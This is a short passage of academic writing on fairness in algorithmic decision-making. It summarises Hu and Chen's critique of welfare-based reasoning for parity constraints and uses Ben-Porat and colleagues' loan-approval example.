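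Hu and Chen warn against making welfare economics the main guide to a just distribution. They say that utility remains a controversial basis for social policy and that computer scientists should also draw on the humanities and other social sciences. They accept that some gaps are objectionable in themselves, and that reducing them can matter more than raising the disadvantaged group's welfare. They object to designers who impose a parity constraint without having any such reason in mind. In Ben-Porat and colleagues' example, the constraint means refusing four reliable borrowers from the group with fewer loans. A designer can defend this if they think the gap in approval rates among repayers is wrong in itself, but not if they imposed the constraint to help that group.
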